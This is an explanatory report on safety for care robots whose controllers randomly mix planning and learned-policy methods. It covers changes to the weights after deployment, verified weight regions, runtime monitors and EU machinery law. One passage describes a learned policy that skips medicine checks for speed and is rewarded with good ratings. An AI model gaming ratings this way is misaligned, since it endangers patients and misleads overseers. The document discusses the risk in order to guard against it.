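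**Announcing the choice** can remove the remaining uncertainty, whether or not the law requires it. The announcement should describe the action, as in "I'll bring the water before the pills today", because the name of the decision method means little to most people. The robot also has to do what it announced. Another draw could change the action, so an announcement works best with one draw per task. It helps less if the person doesn't hear it or forgets it.

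**Drawing only where the outcomes look alike** protects the routine completely. At each decision the robot compares the proposals, draws only if the person wouldn't notice the difference, and otherwise uses the usual method. But the other methods can then never make a visible improvement. If a learned policy detected that someone was thirsty before the planner did, the robot couldn't act on it.

Outcomes that look alike can differ in safety. For example, a medicine the robot has checked looks the same as one it hasn't, so the robot still needs a shield.

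Keeping the weights steady gives people a chance to learn over time what is usual, though it doesn't make any day's draw easier to predict. Suppose the robot does one task a day and draws the usual method with a weight of 0.9. In a 30-day month, a person sees three unusual days on average, but has a 7% chance of seeing six or more. Six is the average at a weight of 0.8, so a month of experience is barely enough to tell the two weights apart.

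A fixed division of labour can avoid the draw. In the architecture of De Benedictis and colleagues, a planner sets the strategy for hours or days, and a policy chooses the individual steps of a conversation within seconds or minutes. A small user evaluation found good usability but didn't compare the design with a mixture. Dividing the work this way seems more natural for a care robot whose planner and policy are good at different things.

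### When the weights change

A change in the weights that looks small to a designer can make a large difference to the person. Suppose the controller draws a method at each step, and a daily routine includes ten decisions on which the methods differ. If the usual method's weight drops from 0.99 to 0.95, the person will see an unusual run on about four days in ten instead of one. If the methods never visibly differ in that routine, the person won't notice the change.

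A change in the weights is more surprising to people who still expect the old behavior. Suppose someone has learned that the robot takes the hallway on 90% of trips and the kitchen on 10%, and the designer then changes both weights to 0.5. Until they adjust, that person will average 1.74 bits of surprise per trip, compared with 1 bit for a newcomer who knows the new weights.

It can also become dangerous. People in the familiarization study moved closer to the arm after seeing how it moved. If an update gave more weight to a method with wider arm movements, they might be standing in the arm's path. No experiment has tested this with a mixture, but the risk is a good reason to tell people about an update and show them the new motion while they stand well back.

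When the weights change, a designer could replay recorded situations in simulation with the old and new weights and list the routines that visibly change. If only the morning walk is affected, the carer can explain that one change. Announcing only the new weights is of little use, because a resident who hears that the learned policy now has a weight of 0.2 can't work out whether the robot will come through the kitchen.

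### When the safeguard steps in

To the person, a runtime safeguard is one more decision method, whose share of the actions depends on how often it intervenes. A stop is easy to understand if a child has just run in front of the robot, but much harder if the safeguard has rejected an unsafe turn that the learned policy proposed. In that case, the person sees the robot stop in an empty corridor but never sees the proposed turn.

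In the earlier example, the learned policy would trigger the backup after an average of about 20 seconds of normal operation. The robot would be safe, but people might conclude that it was broken or that it had detected a danger they had missed. Trying the other methods' proposals first would prevent many of these interruptions, as would a safety filter whose corrections are too small to notice.

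*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's motion and fallback behavior become more predictable as uncertainty increases, with cues that make its next action clear. For example, a care robot could play the same short tone before every safety stop, slow down the same way each time, and say what will happen next. It should skip the tone when there isn't time, because the tone must not delay an emergency stop. The robot should also signal before it starts moving again, because someone may have stepped into its path or leaned on it while it stood still.

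The same work recommends that a robot give way or ask for clarification when its motion can't resolve an ambiguity. A robot that meets a resident in a narrow doorway could stop, say it is waiting, and suspend the draw until the resident has passed. Otherwise a new draw could send it forward just as the resident starts to walk.

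## Weights that change after the robot is in use

Once a robot is in use, its maker may change the mixture weights in a software update, or the robot may adjust them as it learns. Some of the evidence that it was safe with the tested weights then no longer applies, even though the robot looks the same.

Kungurtsev and colleagues' robot uses ratings to adjust its preference weights (how much a patient cares about each goal), but not its mixture weights. After every task, a simulated patient gives up to 5 points each for time, safety, battery use, closeness to the patient and manner of approach. The more a patient cares about a goal, the further the rating drops when the robot does badly on it. For the slowest possible delivery, a patient with a preference weight of 0.50 for time gives about 3 points, and one with a weight of 0.05 gives about 4.8. The robot compares the ratings with the ones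 it predicted and corrects its estimate of the patient's preference weights.

For patients who valued speed, the estimated weight for time rose from 0.20 to about 0.47 over 40 tasks. The robot then tended to take shorter routes, even through riskier corridors. Ratings can therefore change how much risk the robot takes even when the mixture weights stay the same.

A designer could let ratings adjust the mixture weights too. Suppose the learned policy starts with a weight of 2% and gains 0.2 percentage points for every good rating. Patients notice that a delivery is fast, but not that the robot skipped a check. A policy that skips checks to save time may therefore collect good ratings, and fourteen of them would raise its weight to 4.8%.

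Weights can also depend on the learner's confidence, as in Cramer and colleagues' racing car. If training continues during use, the learned policy may get a large weight in a corner where it had a small one the week before. Cramer and colleagues also describe schedules that simply raise the policy's weight as training goes on.

### Which evidence survives

| Evidence | New mixture weights | Retrained policy |
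|---|---|---|
| Shared safe set or other any-weights guarantee | holds | needs a new proof for the policy |
| Runtime safeguard that tests every command | holds | holds |
| Failure probability for a range of weights | holds inside the range | lapses, unless the proof allowed for any policy |
| Failure probability for stated weights | lapses | lapses |
| Test results for the whole mixture | lapse | lapse |

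If a safeguard's test and backup don't depend on the weights, its guarantee still holds when the weights change, but the robot may become much less useful. In the earlier example, the backup was in control 38% of the time when the learned policy had a weight of 10%. Raising that weight to 30% puts the backup in control 65% of the time.

Repeating the tests after every update soon becomes impractical. To be 95% confident that one set of weights has a failure rate below 1%, the maker needs 299 runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that all of forty updates meet that limit, the maker needs 666 such runs for each, or 26,640 in total.

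### A verified region for the weights

The maker can instead prove the property once for a whole set of weights, the *verified region*, and keep the robot's weights inside it. After every learning step, the robot checks whether the new weights are in the region. If they aren't, it replaces them with the nearest weights that are, which is called a *projection*.

In the obstacle example, the robot collides in at most 1% of passes if method B's weight q never exceeds 4.75%. If a learning step proposes to change q by d, the robot sets

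q_new = min(max(q + d, 0), 0.0475)

Suppose the learning step raises q from 4% to 6%. At 6%, the robot would collide in 1.9% of passes. The projection reduces q to 4.75%, so the limit still holds.

This works even if the weight changes during a pass, because the earlier proof holds however the weight varies below the limit. A proof for weights that stay fixed during each run covers only updates between runs.

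The region must also be in one piece. Method B is safe alone, so weights of 95.25% or more would also meet the 1% limit. If the region included them, the robot would replace a proposed weight of 60% with 95.25%, the nearest permitted value. A jump from 4.75% to 95.25% halfway through a pass would almost certainly cause a collision.

With three methods, the projection can also change weights that caused no problem. Suppose the robot may deliver an unchecked medicine in at most 5% of cases. In the earlier example, this probability was v/(v + w), where v is the learned policy's weight and w is the planner's, so the permitted region is v ≤ w/19. Weights of 80% for the planner, 15% for the fuzzy controller and 5% for the policy give a probability of 5.9%, which is too high. The nearest permitted weights are 80.4%, 15.4% and 4.2%, so the projection raises the fuzzy controller's weight even though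 that weight does not affect the probability.

Kungurtsev and colleagues already use a projection to keep their preference weights non-negative and summing to 1. Keeping the weights within a verified region would add conditions to the same step.

If a weight stays at the edge of the region for weeks, the ratings probably favour weights that the maker hasn't verified. The maker can then try to prove a larger region, but the robot must not enlarge it by itself.

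Some test evidence can also stay valid when the weights change within a verified region. In the obstacle example, collisions become more frequent as q rises towards the limit, so a test at the edge of the region covers all smaller weights. However, a robot that collides in 1% of passes has a 5% chance of completing 299 passes without a collision. If the maker lowers the limit on q to 2%, the collision rate at the edge is 0.086%, and the robot has a 77% chance of completing the test without a collision. A maker who wants test evidence as well as a proof therefore needs a smaller region than the proof permits.

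### Retraining the policy

An update to the learned policy is harder to verify than a change to a mixture weight. A mixture weight is a single number, and in the obstacle example the failure probability is a known polynomial in it. Even a small policy network with ten inputs, two layers of 64 neurons and eight outputs has 5,384 adjustable numbers. Ordinary parameter lifting, the usual way to verify a range of weights, can handle about fifteen.

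Retraining can also change the policy's proposals abruptly. Suppose the policy proposes the action with the higher value, and gives "check the medicine" a value of 5.00 and "deliver it" a value of 4.99. A learning step that adds 0.02 to the value of delivering changes the proposal from checking to delivering. By contrast, raising the policy's mixture weight from 4% to 5% increases its share of the decisions by one percentage point.

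One way around this is to assume the policy might propose anything. Suppose method B is a learned policy that training can change in any way, as long as it moves the robot at most 0.1 m sideways per step. If the robot draws B no more than twice in ten steps, it ends at least 0.6 m to the left of its line, whatever B does. A collision takes at least three draws of B, so the 4.75% limit holds for every future version of the policy.

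The limit on B's movement is essential. If an update let B move the robot 0.3 m per step, two draws could be enough for a collision, and the robot might collide in up to 7.9% of passes. The maker would then have to lower the weight limit to about 1.55%. The approach also helps little where a single bad decision can cause the harm, because the bound can't be much lower than the policy's own weight. A runtime safeguard protects better in those cases.

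A software update can invalidate a verified region without changing the weights or the policy, because the limit depends on how often the robot makes decisions. Suppose B has a weight of 16%. If an update cuts the number of decisions on the way to the obstacle from 100 to 10, the collision rate rises from about 1% to 21%. The maker should therefore link each verified region to a software version and not use it with any other.

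### Checking after every learning step

Kungurtsev and colleagues state that deployment would require a certifiable way to verify, after each learning step, that the adapted parameters preserve the constraint guarantees of model predictive control. They list this as an open challenge and warn that, without such a check, safety could decline unnoticed as performance improves. They are writing about the parameters of model predictive control, but the argument also applies to mixture weights.

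The paper also acknowledges that its robot keeps only a single estimate of each learned parameter, so its confidence is the same in situations it has barely seen as in familiar ones. A few unusual ratings could therefore move the weights a long way. Keeping the weights within a verified region limits the damage, and capping the size of each step would slow the change.

The check has to be fast because the robot updates its models after every action. Projecting three weights takes almost no time, but proving a property of a new network can take far longer. The collision-avoidance proof by Katz and colleagues took about ten days. A robot that learned every day would have changed several times before such a proof finished.

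The runtime monitor of Henzinger and colleagues, which checks a safety certificate only for the states the robot might reach next, avoids this delay and can keep running when the weights or the policy change. If the robot observes its state every 0.1 seconds and needs two seconds to stop gently, each check has to cover the next 2.2 seconds, which is the stopping time plus two observation intervals. Two intervals are needed because a check may finish just before the next observation, and its result has to last until the following check finishes.

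Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to explain the saving. At 100 points per dimension, a grid over six state variables has 10¹² points, whereas a single path through the same space needs about 100. The monitor checks a region around the path, so the real saving is smaller. A successful check shows that the robot can still stop in time, but not that the new policy will remain safe later, so it can't replace approval of the update.

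*VeRecycle*, the 2025 work on certificates for random systems, reuses an old certificate when the system's behavior has changed only in a known part of the state space. This would suit an update that changes the weights in one room. But retraining a network can change its proposals anywhere, so the maker would first have to find out where the old and new versions differ.

### What European law asks

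As of October 2026, the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive still applies to new machines. The Machinery Regulation will replace it on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an overview by EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks. The regulation excludes most household appliances for domestic use, so the maker of a home robot must first determine whether the regulation covers it.

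The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) mentions machines that learn new actions. The maker's risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresees at the time of sale and risks from intended changes in the machine's behavior. A maker who plans to let the weights change during use therefore has to assess the risks of those changes before selling the first robot. The maker must also assess how the planner, the learned policy and the fuzzy controller interact, because the safety of the whole machine depends on it, so a separate proof for each would not be enough.

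The preamble also explains when a change requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows that a machine meets the law. A change requires one if the maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Learning inside a verified region that the maker documented in advance should not meet these conditions. An unplanned update that raises the learned policy's weight from 5% to 50% and makes a new safeguard necessary probably would.

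Annex III of the Regulation gives the detailed requirements. In outline, a machine with self-evolving behavior must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must record data on safety-related decisions. Settings that the machine generates, including while it learns, must not change in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. A verified region is a direct way to meet this last requirement.

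The machine must also communicate its planned actions to people where appropriate. This is difficult when the controller randomly picks a method at each step. If the usual method has a weight of 0.9 and the methods always choose different actions, an announcement of the usual method's next five actions will be right about all five only 59% of the time.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that need assessment by an independent body. Two concern machine learning: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behavior that ensure safety functions, and machinery with such systems built in. A safety filter that keeps learning would fall under these categories. There is a good case that a learned policy that only chooses tasks, behind a fixed and verified safeguard, would not.

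The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour" in technical terms, as Cristal Standards (2025) points out in a blog post, where it argues that the term covers more than many technologists would expect. A maker therefore shouldn't assume that a network is exempt just because its training ended before the sale.

### The amended AI Act

The duties for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's first annex, but hardly any of them apply to products covered by Section B. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

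The duties will return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to it, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, logging, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP expects that a maker will generally need one conformity assessment instead of two, but notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

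If the robot is sold as a medical device, however, the AI Act's own high-risk duties can apply to it directly from 2 August 2028, because medical devices remain in Section A.

The amendment also redefines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The preamble excludes from the first test any system that serves only purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or convenience. A policy that chooses songs should therefore not qualify. A policy that decides when to deliver medicine is harder to classify, because its purpose is service but its failure could endanger someone.

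The AI Act's high-risk rules could apply to the care robot earlier because of how it learns. Kungurtsev and colleagues suggest that it could read a person's emotions as feedback, for example from facial expressions. Emotion recognition is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. A robot that asks for a rating from 1 to 10 would avoid this problem, and its maker would know more precisely what the person was rating.

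### What a maker could show an assessor

Technical standards normally turn such laws into tests, but EUROGIP notes that harmonised AI standards under the Machinery Regulation aren't available yet. Until they are, makers may rely on harmonised standards for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

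ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, is the starting point for a care robot. Its first edition dates from 2014, and a revision extends it to service robots in general. Before basing a safety case on the standard, a maker should confirm which edition is current and whether it gives any legal presumption of conformity under the new Regulation.

The strongest evidence a maker of a mixed controller could offer today is a proof for the runtime safeguard and a demonstration that every command passes through it. The maker could add the verified region of weights, the code that projects the weights into that region, and results from tests at its edge. With logs of the weights, which method was drawn and the software version, the assessor could reconstruct any decision. If the robot keeps learning, a failure probability for the original weights would be weak evidence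 on its own.

The rules give little guidance on randomness inside the controller, and none of them sets a limit for harm that results from a random draw. Read strictly, a ban on settings that "could" lead to a hazardous situation excludes every region in which a collision is possible. But assessors also consider how likely and how severe the harm is, so they might accept a very small probability.

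The hardware standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety-related control systems by their probability of dangerous failure per hour, and a common grade, performance level d, requires less than one in a million. This limit doesn't formally apply to a random draw, because the draw is part of the design and not a hardware fault. If an assessor used it anyway, a robot that passes ten obstacles an hour could give method B a weight of at most about 0.094%, not 4.75%. It therefore makes more sense to let the robot draw only among actions that have already passed the safeguard.
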